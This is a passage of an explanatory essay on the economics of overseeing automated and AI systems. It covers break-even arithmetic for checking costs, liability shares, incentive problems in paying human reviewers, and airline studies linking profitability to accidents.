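# Does competition cut oversight spending first? Monitoring, auditing and maintenance costs when they decide whether automation pays

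## What oversight costs and how it decides whether automation pays

Oversight spending is what an operator pays for the staff, tools and time needed to monitor, check, audit and maintain an automated system. Autopilots, bank fraud filters and language models that draft contracts all need some oversight because machines make errors and the conditions they work in change. This spending reduces what the operator saves by replacing human work. When those savings are small, the cost of oversight can determine whether the system is worth running.

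A common worry is that operators cut oversight spending first when margins are thin, and that competition drives them to it. The worry applies to airlines and nuclear plants as much as to AI companies. It combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and separating them takes a little arithmetic about when automation pays.

### What counts as oversight, and why it is easy to cut

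The University of Pennsylvania's health system runs an algorithm that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to talk with them about treatment and end-of-life wishes. Monitoring, in the form of a routine check, revealed that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at its predictions during the covid pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. An audit is a deeper and less frequent examination. At Stanford, auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. Maintenance means adjusting an algorithm when its accuracy slips, which can happen when a hospital switches laboratory providers and the data that feed the algorithm change.

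Computing, hardware, licences and electricity are running costs, not oversight. Fines and damages after an accident belong to the loss. It is harder to say what counts as oversight when people step in very often. Presto, an American company, sold restaurants a voice system that took drive-thru orders. The US securities regulator, the SEC, found in a 2025 order that workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of the orders placed through the company's own version of the technology. Oversight on that scale is most of the original job, moved to a cheaper country. Presto later tested a version without the human check. About 70% of orders had needed human intervention earlier that year, according to Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, and the company warned restaurants in the test that the new version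 would probably do worse at first. Companies often give a respectable reason for cutting oversight, and Presto's chief executive argued that the human agents stepped in too often and kept the system from learning, which may well have been true.

A manager who cuts oversight knows exactly how much it saves this quarter, while the resulting harm may take years to appear, or never appear. Penn's algorithm failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. Some of those patients may have gone through chemotherapy they would have declined, but nobody can identify them, and the hospital was never billed for the harm. Monitoring is also the main source of evidence that monitoring is worth paying for. Without the routine check, Penn's managers would have seen lower spending and an algorithm that seemed to work.

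Some harms are easy to trace but very rare. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, estimate that tighter oversight, with human approval for unusual orders and a quick way to halt trading, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million. They estimate that these measures cost $1 million to $5 million a year. At $5 million, the oversight pays for itself if a failure on this scale would otherwise happen more than about once in 70 years. These numbers are rough because the paper's failure probability comes from this one event. Since such failures are so rare, most managers who skipped the measures would never see one, and their decision would look prudent.

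### The break-even condition

For the firm that runs it, an automated system pays when

a + m + s·p(m)·L < h

where

- h is the cost of having people do one task;
- a is the running cost of the system per task;
- m is oversight spending per task;
- p(m) is the error rate, which falls as m rises;
- L is the loss that one error causes, whoever suffers it;
- s is the liability share, the fraction of that loss that the operator itself pays for, through damages, fines, lost customers or shutdowns.

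Automation breaks even when the two sides are equal. People also make errors, so h should include what those errors cost the firm. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) includes reviewers' errors in a version of this calculation for fraud checks. It starts with the review costs that automation saves, subtracts the fraud that the software approves but a reviewer would have caught, adds the fraud that the software blocks but a reviewer would have missed, and subtracts the cost of turning away honest customers. Setting the total to zero gives the cost per review at which automation breaks even.

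Simpler rules have no separate term for m. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* compares the price of a computer-vision system with the wages it would save, and finds that automation is cost-effective for only 23% of the pay that goes to vision tasks. In one example, a bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. A camera system could save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. Even if the system were nearly free, having a baker spend an hour a day checking its results would use up around $6,000 of that saving.

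*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on professional work, provides measured costs for the same calculation. It priced 220 tasks drawn from 44 occupations. A human expert took 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. An expert took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, a verification cost of $86. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its attempts for less than a dollar each, 474 times cheaper than the expert, but its work beat the expert's only 39% of the time. If a reviewer reads each attempt and an expert redoes the ones that fall short, the average task costs about $307, and the cost advantage falls from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. For the older GPT-4o, which was thousands of times cheaper than the expert but had a win rate of 12.5%, the same procedure costs about $402, more than using the expert alone. The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which made up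 roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures when experts graded them.

Models have since improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. If a tie counts as good enough and review still costs $86, redoing the failures adds only about $55 per task. Review then makes up about three-fifths of the bill, compared with a little over a quarter with GPT-5. So better models can make oversight more tempting to cut, because it becomes a larger share of the bill as other costs fall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) centres on a similar worry. It treats affordable human verification as a hurdle that automation must clear separately from cheap output, and the experts who can verify that output are scarce.

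*From Hype to ROI* (2026) models security teams that adopt language models and finds that teams that keep human review can be confident of a profit only when the upfront investment is low. Reviewing only critical cases lets the project bear a much larger investment, and it helps far more than eliminating the cost of errors. The alternative, buying a system accurate enough to need little checking, quickly gets expensive. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) find that the cost of accuracy climbs steeply as a system approaches perfection, so keeping people on for part of the task is often the cheapest arrangement.

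### A worked example

In practice, s is often well below one. Workplace injuries in the United States give a rough idea of its size. A 2015 report by OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, found that employers paid 21% of the costs through workers' compensation. Injured workers' families bore 50% and taxpayers 16% (WCBE, 2015). These costs include lost wages, medical expenses and rehabilitation, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Workplace injury, illness costs being foisted on workers, government*. Employers may also pay for injuries in other ways, such as lost production, so 21% is probably a low estimate of s. OSHA called the share employers don't pay a subsidy and argued that it weakens the incentive to keep workplaces safe.

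Suppose a task costs $10 when people do it and $2 when a machine does it. Each machine error causes $200 of harm. The firm can check the machine's work fully or lightly.

| Per task | Full checking | Light checking |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost (a) | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Oversight spending (m) | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| Error rate (p) | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected harm (p × L) | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Total, counting all harm (s = 1) | $9.00 | $13.00 |
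| Total the firm pays at s = 0.2 | $8.20 | $5.00 |

When all the harm is counted, automation with full checking costs a dollar less than human work, and automation with light checking costs more than human work. A firm with a liability share of 0.2 pays $8.20 with full checks and $5 with light ones, so it checks lightly and saves $3.20. This raises other people's expected losses from $0.80 to $8 per task. That $8 is an externality, a harm that a firm's decision causes to others.

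The firm's choice changes where the two totals are equal, 8 + s = 3 + 10s, which gives s = 5/9. Above that value, the firm checks fully out of self-interest alone. If an error cost $100 instead of $200, full checking would spend an extra $5 to prevent $4.50 of harm, and light checking would be the right choice for everyone. So a cut in oversight doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

The externality drives the cut in this example, since a monopolist with s = 0.2 would save the same $3.20 and check just as lightly. Competition affects whether a firm can afford to do better. A monopolist that charges $10 can pay for full checks out of its profits, and might do so if its owners care about their reputation or their consciences. Once rivals who check lightly have driven the price down towards $5, a firm with costs of $8.20 cannot match them and stay in business. Risks that firms create jointly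 are even harder for one firm to fix alone. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off.

Now suppose the cost of human work, h, falls to $8.50 per task. For a firm that bears all the harm (s = 1), automation with full checks costs $9 and no longer pays. Light checking would cost that firm $13, so it should go back to human workers. For a firm with s = 0.2, the fully checked system costs the firm $8.20 and still saves it 30 cents per task, but the lightly checked system costs it only $5 and saves it $3.50.

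The cost of human work, h, affects whether a firm automates, but not whether it then chooses full or light checking. A firm that minimises its own costs would therefore have cut its checks while margins were still wide, and a thin margin gives it no new reason to cut. Cuts near the break-even point need another explanation. Perhaps the firm used to check more than its own interest required and can no longer afford to. Or it may have already dismissed its human workers, so that withdrawing the system would cost more than running it badly.

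### Three claims to test

The worry about competition and oversight contains three claims:

1. Firms cut oversight before they cut other costs.
2. The cuts cluster near the break-even point.
3. Competition causes the cuts.

Any of these could hold without the others. A government agency with a frozen budget might cut its auditors first even though it has no competitors. Competition might also gradually reduce oversight across a whole industry, including at firms that are far from break-even.

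Testing whether oversight is cut first requires comparing it with other spending inside the same firm. The claim would be supported if oversight budgets fell earlier than spending on sales, development or production, or by a larger fraction. Proportional cuts count against it, as when a company lays off a third of its inspectors along with a third of all its staff. So do cases where firms protect oversight while cutting elsewhere. Spending can also fall because checking got cheaper. A railroad that inspects the same track just as well for half the money has not reduced its oversight. Error rates and the share of work checked are therefore better measures than budgets, where they are available.

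Comparing firms close to the line with firms well clear of it on either side would test the clustering claim. The evidence supports the claim if firms that barely meet a profit target cut oversight more than both comfortable firms and firms with hopeless losses. The claim fails if comfortable firms cut just as readily, as the example with s = 0.2 suggests they might, or if firms near the line mostly respond by withdrawing the automated system.

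The effect of competition is the hardest of the three to isolate, because competition usually comes with thin margins, which recession, debt or bad management can also cause. Competition could even increase oversight. The liability share includes lost customers, and customers can only leave if they have somewhere else to go. Where they can see the errors and suffer from them directly, a new rival might raise s past 5/9 and push a firm into full checking. In race models, developers gain by arriving first and can go faster by spending less on safety, so competition can also lead to the same cuts through speed instead of price.

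The best evidence would come from an outside change, such as deregulation or the entry of a rival, that exposes some firms to competition but not similar ones. If only the exposed firms then cut oversight, competition is the likely cause. If monopolies and public agencies cut it just as much, or if cuts follow a new cap on damages or a weakening of the regulator while competition stays the same, the liability share is the better explanation.

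## Economic models of how much checking a firm will buy

The break-even example treated the cost of a check as fixed, but it depends on how long a mistake takes to show up, how experienced the checker is, and how the firm pays the checker to stay attentive. All of these can change as machines improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, models delay and experience, while Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School study pay. Both studies give reasons to expect less checking as AI gets better, whether or not firms compete. The older economics of product liability suggests that competition often has no effect on safety.

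### When a check costs more than the firm will pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu line up tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and give each a number i between 0 and 1. Each task then has two costs:

cost to automate = i / K_C

cost to verify = w · t_fb / S_nm

where

- K_C is the scale of automation: computing power multiplied by the knowledge available to the system;
- w is the wage of a skilled person;
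- t_fb is feedback latency, the time before the truth about an output comes out, which is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment;
- S_nm is the checkers' stock of experience. The letters "nm" stand for "non-measurable", because this is know-how that nobody has yet turned into data.

Experience lowers the cost of checking because experienced people can often tell how work will turn out without waiting for the result. A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below w. It can afford to check the task when the cost to verify is below the verification budget B, the most it will pay for a check. These two thresholds divide tasks into four zones.

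| | Checking costs less than B | Checking costs B or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation costs less than w** | Safe Industrial Zone: machines do the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: machines do the work and nobody checks it |
| **Automation costs w or more** | Human Artisan Zone: people do work that others can afford to check | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that is too costly to check |

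Take a task with w = 60, t_fb = 1 and B = 40, which a machine can do for 10. If S_nm is 2, a check costs 30, so the firm automates the task and checks the results. If S_nm falls to 1, a check costs 60. The machine is still cheap and works as well as before, so the firm keeps running it but stops checking, which moves the task from verified to unverified deployment.

The model compares the cost of the machine and the cost of the check with separate thresholds and never adds them. At the lower level of experience, the machine and the check together cost 70, more than the 60 a person would cost, so a firm that had to check would go back to human workers. A machine that costs 30 with a check that costs 35 falls in the Safe Industrial Zone, although the total of 65 is more than the cost of the worker they replace. The zones help show where checking will be scarce, but the break-even condition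 is a better guide to what a single firm will do.

In an extension of the model, the firm chooses its checking budget, B, by weighing the cost of checking against the losses it bears from unchecked failures. When harm is diffuse or the law is weakly enforced, those losses are close to zero and the budget falls to the minimum. Deploying a system unverified is then rational for the firm, for the same reason that a firm with a low liability share checks lightly in the break-even example. The chosen budget rises with the number of AI agents the firm runs, because more is at stake, and falls as the agents become better at doing what people intended.

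Catalini and colleagues often blame competitive pressure for unverified deployment, but the number of rivals doesn't appear in that calculation. Other firms do matter in two of their other arguments. First, checking produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that rivals can use for free, so each firm buys less checking than would be best for all of them. Second, if customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they won't pay extra for it, and careful firms lose business to careless ones.

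Slow feedback can lead a firm to check too little even when it pays for its own mistakes. One of the paper's examples is Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that closed in 2021 after its pricing model had systematically overvalued houses. Zillow bore the losses itself, so stricter liability would not have helped much, but finding out sooner that the prices were wrong might have.

### How automation could make checking dearer

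Experience falls in the worked example because automation removes the junior work in which people acquire it. In the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work (T_m) and on simulated practice (T_sim), and fades at a rate d, so it settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d. If d is 10% a year and people spend a fifth of their time on routine work and none on simulated practice, experience settles at 2. If automation then halves the routine work, experience gradually falls towards 1.

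With these numbers, experience takes about seven years after the change to fall below 1.5, at which point the check exceeds the budget of 40. A manager who stops hiring juniors would therefore see years of savings first, and might reasonably hope to hire experts trained elsewhere when they are needed. If every firm hopes to do this, no firm will train the experts. Spending 5% of people's time on simulated practice would be just enough to hold experience at 1.5, if practice teaches as well as real work does.

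Some evidence supports the first step. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. The falls were concentrated where AI replaced tasks, while employment held steady or grew where AI assisted people. But fewer junior jobs today do not show that checking will cost more later, and a rise in that cost would take years to observe.

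The conclusion also depends on pay. Catalini and colleagues note that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience, in which case more experienced checkers cost more per check despite working faster. Taken literally, this reverses the worked example. If pay rises with the square of experience, a checker with half the experience earns 15 instead of 60, and the check costs 15 instead of 30. Losing experience makes checking more expensive only if wages don't fall too far with it, or if scarcity pushes them up. A novice's check may also miss more, which the cost formula leaves out.

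*The Institutional Window* (2026), building on work by Singh and colleagues, reaches a similar worry by a different route. It assumes that people keep up their skills by dealing with the AI's failures, and that skills fade when they don't. The share of cases that people must work on to stay in practice is then

h_min = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from failures and γ is how quickly skill fades. With φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, people must work on a third of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 98% when it fails 0.1% of the time. Keeping people in practice would then use up nearly all the labour that automation was supposed to save.

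This result depends heavily on the assumption that only failures teach. When the paper instead assumes that checking a correct case teaches a tenth as much as checking a failure, the required share rises only from 21% to 33% over the same range. The size of the problem therefore depends on how people learn from routine checking, which probably differs between reading X-rays and approving invoices.

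Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that routine human work will disappear. They fitted their cost model to data on 420 computer-vision tasks, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts, and found that most of the labour savings available to individual firms came from partial automation. Workers who still do part of a task get some practice at it. They get less when many firms share one AI service, because the firms can then spread the cost of building a more accurate system and leave people only a small part of the work.

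A firm short of experienced checkers may use another AI to check work. In the Catalini model, the cost of AI checking falls as computing grows and eventually drops below the human wage, so the share of work that counts as checked rises. But the two systems may make the same mistakes. Suppose a system errs on 5% of tasks and a checker misses a tenth of the errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any type of error, 0.5% of tasks go out wrong. If half the errors come from a blind spot the two systems share, and the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, 2.75% of tasks go out wrong. The firm's records would show every task as checked in both cases.

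Catalini and colleagues represent this overlap with a penalty that they assume, rather than estimate, to be much greater than one. They also take the wage, the verification budget and the growth of automation as given, and assume that automation reduces routine human work. These assumptions imply that what machines can do outgrows people's ability to check it, but how soon this happens, or whether better checking tools prevent it, is an open empirical question.

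### Paying a checker who almost never finds anything

Even a firm with plenty of experienced people has to get them to check the AI's output. Bastani and Cachon find that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the checker must put effort into reviewing output that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep up that effort rises sharply as failures become rare.

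An employer usually can't see whether a checker read the output carefully or just clicked "approve", so it has to pay for results instead. Suppose a careful check costs the checker $1 worth of effort and catches every failure. The employer could pay a bonus for each failure caught, but then checking is worthwhile to the checker only if the bonus is at least $1 divided by the failure rate. It could also pay for each correct final output, whether or not the checker had to fix anything.

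| AI failure rate | Smallest bonus per caught failure | Average bonus cost per task | Smallest payment per correct output | Average payment per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1 | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The firm pays the $1,000 bonus for catching an error only once in a thousand tasks, so it costs an average of $1 per task, which equals the value of the checker's effort. Paying for correct output instead is far more expensive. If the AI fails on 0.1% of tasks, a checker who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and earns almost as much as a diligent one. Checking properly raises the chance of payment by only 0.1 percentage points, so the payment must be $1,000 to justify $1 of effort, and the firm owes it on every task.

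Bastani and Cachon's paradox concerns paying checkers for accuracy, which is the expensive way to pay them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats it as a special case of a general result. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must be at least some constant divided by the failure rate. More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for a good overall record, may reduce the problem but don't remove it. Under these rules, the proven minimum payment grows only with the logarithm of one over the failure rate. For a checker who doesn't mind risk, going from 10% failures to 0.1% triples that minimum, whereas under proportional pay the minimum rises a hundredfold.

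Their proof doesn't cover a bonus for caught failures, because that bonus depends on an extra piece of information, whether the AI was wrong to begin with. But someone who reviews ten contracts a day would wait about 100 working days for a $1,000 bonus, and most people want extra pay for that kind of uncertainty. The firm must also confirm that each reported failure was real, since a large bonus gives reviewers a strong incentive to invent failures.

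Yin and colleagues instead propose that the firm deliberately plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay checkers a bonus for catching them. If it plants errors in 5% of tasks, a $20 bonus is enough to make a $1 check worthwhile, at an average cost of $1 per task however reliable the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes, or checkers will learn to spot them and approve everything else. If people learn as much from planted errors as from real ones, planting them in 5% of tasks would also cut the share of cases people must work on to stay in practice, from 98% to about half in the earlier example. The firm would also learn how many errors its checkers miss, which it otherwise rarely knows.

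A firm that keeps paying for accuracy has good reason to give up on checking. At a failure rate of 10%, paying $10 per task makes sense if a failure costs the firm at least $100. At 0.1%, paying $1,000 per task makes sense only if a failure costs at least $1 million. Wharton describes three options for managers: adopt the advanced system late or in a limited way, run it alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a similar trade-off between the quality of an AI's choices and the need to keep people motivated to learn about the decision. These points apply equally to monopolies, government offices and firms with rivals.

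Buying less checking may also be the right response. In an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people. Having people work with the AI's predictions more widely added almost nothing. A firm that dropped human review of confident cases would therefore spend less on oversight and get no worse results, as long as the AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors. The policy offers no protection against confident mistakes, which planted errors are best suited to test.

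### When competition leaves safety alone

In standard product-liability economics, competition need not make products less safe. The reasoning uses the same quantities as the break-even condition: running cost a, oversight spending m, error rate p(m), loss per error L and liability share s. Suppose the buyer is the person an error hurts, and knows the risk. A buyer who would pay v for a flawless product will pay less for a risky one, by the amount of harm they expect to bear themselves:

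price = v − (1 − s)·p(m)·L

The firm's profit per unit is this price minus its running cost, its oversight spending and its own share of the harm:

profit = v − (1 − s)·p(m)·L − a − m − s·p(m)·L = v − a − m − p(m)·L

The liability share drops out because whatever harm the firm doesn't pay for in court, it pays for through a lower price. The firm earns the most per unit by choosing the m that minimizes m + p(m)·L, which is also the best level for society. Competition affects v by changing how many units firms sell and how much buyers pay, but the best m doesn't depend on v. This result is called "separability" because the choice of safety is separate from the structure of the market. A monopolist sells fewer units at a higher price, but each is as safe as a competitive firm's.

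In the break-even example, buyers who knew they bore 80% of the harm would pay up to $7.20 more for full checking, which costs the firm only $3.20 more. A firm that checked lightly would therefore lose its customers to one that checked fully. Full liability (s = 1) also leads to full checking, even if buyers know nothing about the risk, because the firm then pays for all the harm directly.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the conditions needed for liability to produce efficient care: rational and well-informed parties, no other market failures, and courts that work as the law intends. Several of these conditions often fail, and competition matters more in some failures than in others.

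**Hidden quality.** If buyers can't see how carefully a firm checks, it can't charge more for careful checking, and a firm with low liability checks too little. This applies equally to a monopolist until reputation is considered. Suppose a firm in the break-even example secretly switches to light checks, saving $3.20 per task, and customers find out after a year and leave for good. A monopolist that had charged $10 and earned $1.80 per task would lose more than it had gained within two years of their leaving. A competitive firm that had earned 10 cents per task would take 32 years to lose as much. Competition can therefore weaken oversight by thinning margins, which leaves a firm with less to lose from being found out, although rivals can also make it easier for customers to leave.

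**Harmed third parties.** A pedestrian hit by someone else's car got no discount for the risk. Such harm affects the firm's choice only through s, whether or not the firm has rivals. Trout therefore finds that insurers have more scope to improve safety in accidents that hurt outsiders than in those that hurt customers, because market pressure already adds to liability when customers are hurt.

**Fixed costs.** The separability argument assumes safety costs a certain amount per unit. But audits and safety research often cost the same however much a firm sells, and Trout lists such upfront costs among the ways competition distorts incentives. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and prevents 10 cents of harm per unit. A monopolist that sells two million units and pays for all the harm will buy the audit. Five rivals that sell 400,000 units each will not, because each would prevent only $40,000 of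 harm. If one audit could serve all five, they should share it, but competitors may be reluctant to cooperate or may hope someone else will pay.

### Firms too poor to pay

A firm can't pay damages larger than its assets, however strict the law is. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. If a firm with $10 million causes a $1 billion disaster, it pays at most 1% of the damages. Suppose better monitoring costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.1%. It would prevent $9 million of expected harm a year but save the firm only $90,000 in expected damages.

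The firm would buy the monitoring out of self-interest only if it had more than about $111 million to lose. This changes the earlier conclusion that a thin margin gives a cost-minimising firm no new reason to cut its checks. A firm whose assets shrink from $150 million to $100 million after a few bad years falls below that threshold and has a reason to drop monitoring that used to be worth buying. Competition could cause the losses, but a recession or heavy debt would have the same effect. The prospect of a government bailout can also limit what a firm stands to lose, even while it is still rich.

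Compulsory insurance is one remedy, since an insurer with enough capital can pay for harm that the firm can't. The insurer can also charge careless firms more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. This pressure has to outweigh the effect of the insurance itself, which weakens a firm's incentive to take care by protecting it from the consequences of its mistakes. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers can achieve this with frontier AI developers, but only under a carefully designed mandate. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win market share, and Trout favours a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally owned by the developers it covers.

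## Airlines and other firms close to their profit targets

If several years of poor profits give a firm reason to drop monitoring it used to pay for, accidents should become more common. US airlines are a good test of this because even privately held carriers must disclose their finances, and federal investigators record every accident. Airlines could also get away with cutting for some time. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that passengers can't tell one mainstream airline's safety from another's, so a careless carrier could charge the usual fare for years before its crash rate visibly rose.

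### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The statistical model treats accidents as rare random events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(b × operating margin + other factors)

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating expenses, before interest and taxes. Rose used the previous year's margin so that the cost of a crash couldn't lower the margin used to explain it. The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience and a separate term for each year, which accounts for anything that made all airlines safer or riskier that year.

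The estimate of b was −0.97, which means that a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with about 7% fewer accidents (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42). Chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 7% of the time, so this estimate is fairly weak evidence by itself. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. The result is therefore unlikely to be merely an effect of good management, which might both raise profits and prevent crashes.

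The link was strongest among small carriers (fewer than 75,000 departures a year). For them, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, while the six largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish that the groups differ, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that did not become accidents. An extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small carriers. At the largest carriers, higher profits went with more reported incidents, which may partly reflect airlines' willingness to report them.

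Rose suggests that large airlines can borrow or draw on reserves in a bad year, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, may watch them more closely. Because they have more flights, a decline in safety is also easier to notice in their accident records. Small airlines would therefore be freer to vary their safety spending, and more likely to need the money they could save by cutting it.

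Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) studied 110 airlines in 26 countries from 1990 to 2009 and also found that more profitable carriers had fewer accidents. But Rose had no usable data on safety spending, so the accident counts can't show whether less profitable airlines cut inspections, kept older planes, hired less experienced pilots or worked their crews harder.

### Why deregulation did not bring more accidents

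Until 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board suppressed price competition between airlines. The government then phased out its control of fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place. If competition makes airlines skimp on safety, they should have done so then.

The accident record doesn't suggest that airlines neglected maintenance after deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reports that accidents per million departures at the established airlines fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with an equipment failure, the kind poor maintenance should cause, fell by 71%. Rose also describes a study by Kennet of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, airlines waited longer between visits to the maintenance shop, but engines were no more likely to shut down. The airlines had probably just become more efficient, although the maintenance visits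 alone would suggest a cut in oversight.

This is compatible with the link between profits and accidents. Rose's 1990 estimate compares airlines within the same year, so it can't show whether all of them became riskier together. It matters for deregulation only if deregulation reduced margins, and even then the effect would be hard to see. If deregulation had cut every airline's margin by five percentage points, accidents would have been about 5% more common than otherwise. The airlines in the sample averaged about 33 accidents a year, or roughly 260 in eight years, and chance typically moves a total of that size by about 6%. Better aircraft and air traffic control would have hidden the increase anyway.

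Competition may also have made crashes more expensive for airlines. In research that Rose reviews, Borenstein and Zimmerman found that a fatal accident had almost no effect on demand for an airline's flights under regulation. After deregulation, an airline that had a fatal accident lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of a month's traffic, worth over $100 million in revenue on average. This estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely distinguishable from zero, but it is consistent with customers having gained other airlines to choose from. Such a loss would have raised the airlines' liability share.

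New airlines are a possible exception. In 1979–86, passengers on new jet carriers had about a one in 870,000 chance of dying per flight, several times the risk across US jet airlines as a whole. But these deaths came from only three accidents, at three of the 19 new carriers, and most studies of all accidents found new carriers no worse than established ones. Weak evidence even suggested that new carriers spent relatively more on maintenance (Savage, 1999, *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*).

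Savage, however, extended the data to 1996 and found that the accident rate had stopped falling around 1980, leaving it well above where it would have been if the trend of the 1960s and 1970s had continued. He attributes this mainly to a lack of progress in safety technology, which he doesn't blame on deregulation. He estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives a year because cheaper flights led people to fly instead of drive. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978.

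Deregulation exposed all the major airlines to competition at about the same time, so there is no similar group of protected airlines to compare them with. A modest harm from competition might not show up in these figures, but a large one probably would. US nuclear plants offer a clearer comparison, and the results there after electricity deregulation suggest, if anything, that safety improved.

### Accidents near the target

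Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that an airline was most likely to have an accident when its profit was close to its target, judged by its recent performance. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a plane struck by a baggage cart, and the pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

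Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. He thinks people close to a goal take more risks without realising it, while those far above or below it feel less pressure. If so, risk could rise without any change in an airline's safety budget, for instance if a supervisor approves a borderline repair to keep a flight on schedule. Madsen also called the effect "still very small" in The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012), because flying is already so safe.

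Rose and Madsen both find that risk falls as an airline's profit rises above its usual level. They disagree about airlines that are doing badly. In Rose's model these airlines are the most dangerous, while in Madsen's they are safer than airlines close to their profit targets.

Earlier studies may disagree partly because they fitted a straight line to a relationship in which risk peaks at the profit target. Suppose risk is 100 at the target, 93 when profit is 10% above or below it, and 86 when profit is 20% above or below. A researcher who studied mostly airlines above target would conclude that profit makes airlines safer, one who studied mostly airlines below target would conclude the opposite, and a balanced sample would show no relationship. Madsen thinks this is why earlier studies contradicted each other.

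Madsen's peak near the profit target probably doesn't explain Rose's result. The link she found was strongest when she compared each airline with its own long-run average. Good and bad years should roughly balance in that comparison, so a symmetrical peak should mostly cancel out. The two studies cover different decades and define normal profit differently, so Madsen could still be right about the later period. But Fardnia and colleagues found Rose's pattern in an international sample covering nearly the same years as Madsen's. An analysis that included both the level of profit and its distance from the target could show which matters more.

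It is also possible that failing airlines cut some kinds of safety spending and increase others. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes research in which low-profit airlines were more likely than high-profit ones to replace aircraft after an accident that destroyed a plane. Among airlines with good safety records, low-profit carriers increased their aircraft sales by 55% and high-profit carriers by 29%. The researchers suggest that senior managers at a struggling airline fear it wouldn't survive another crash, and may be compensating for cost-cutting elsewhere. One would expect the opposite from a firm with nothing left to lose, so this could help explain why Madsen found lower risk among airlines far below their profit targets.

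Madsen expected the same peak near the profit target in industries such as mining and nuclear power. But Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, found the reverse among privately held British manufacturers, so the peak isn't a general rule. The further a firm's profit was from its target, in either direction, the more likely a court was to find it in breach of safety or environmental rules. British authorities generally prosecute only serious or persistent violations, so these cases may reflect desperation at failing firms and overconfidence at successful ones. Madsen's accidents include many minor slips, which mild everyday pressure more plausibly explains.

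### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

Companies listed on the stock market have another target, the earnings that analysts forecast for them each quarter, and their share price can fall sharply if they miss it. eBay's shares fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

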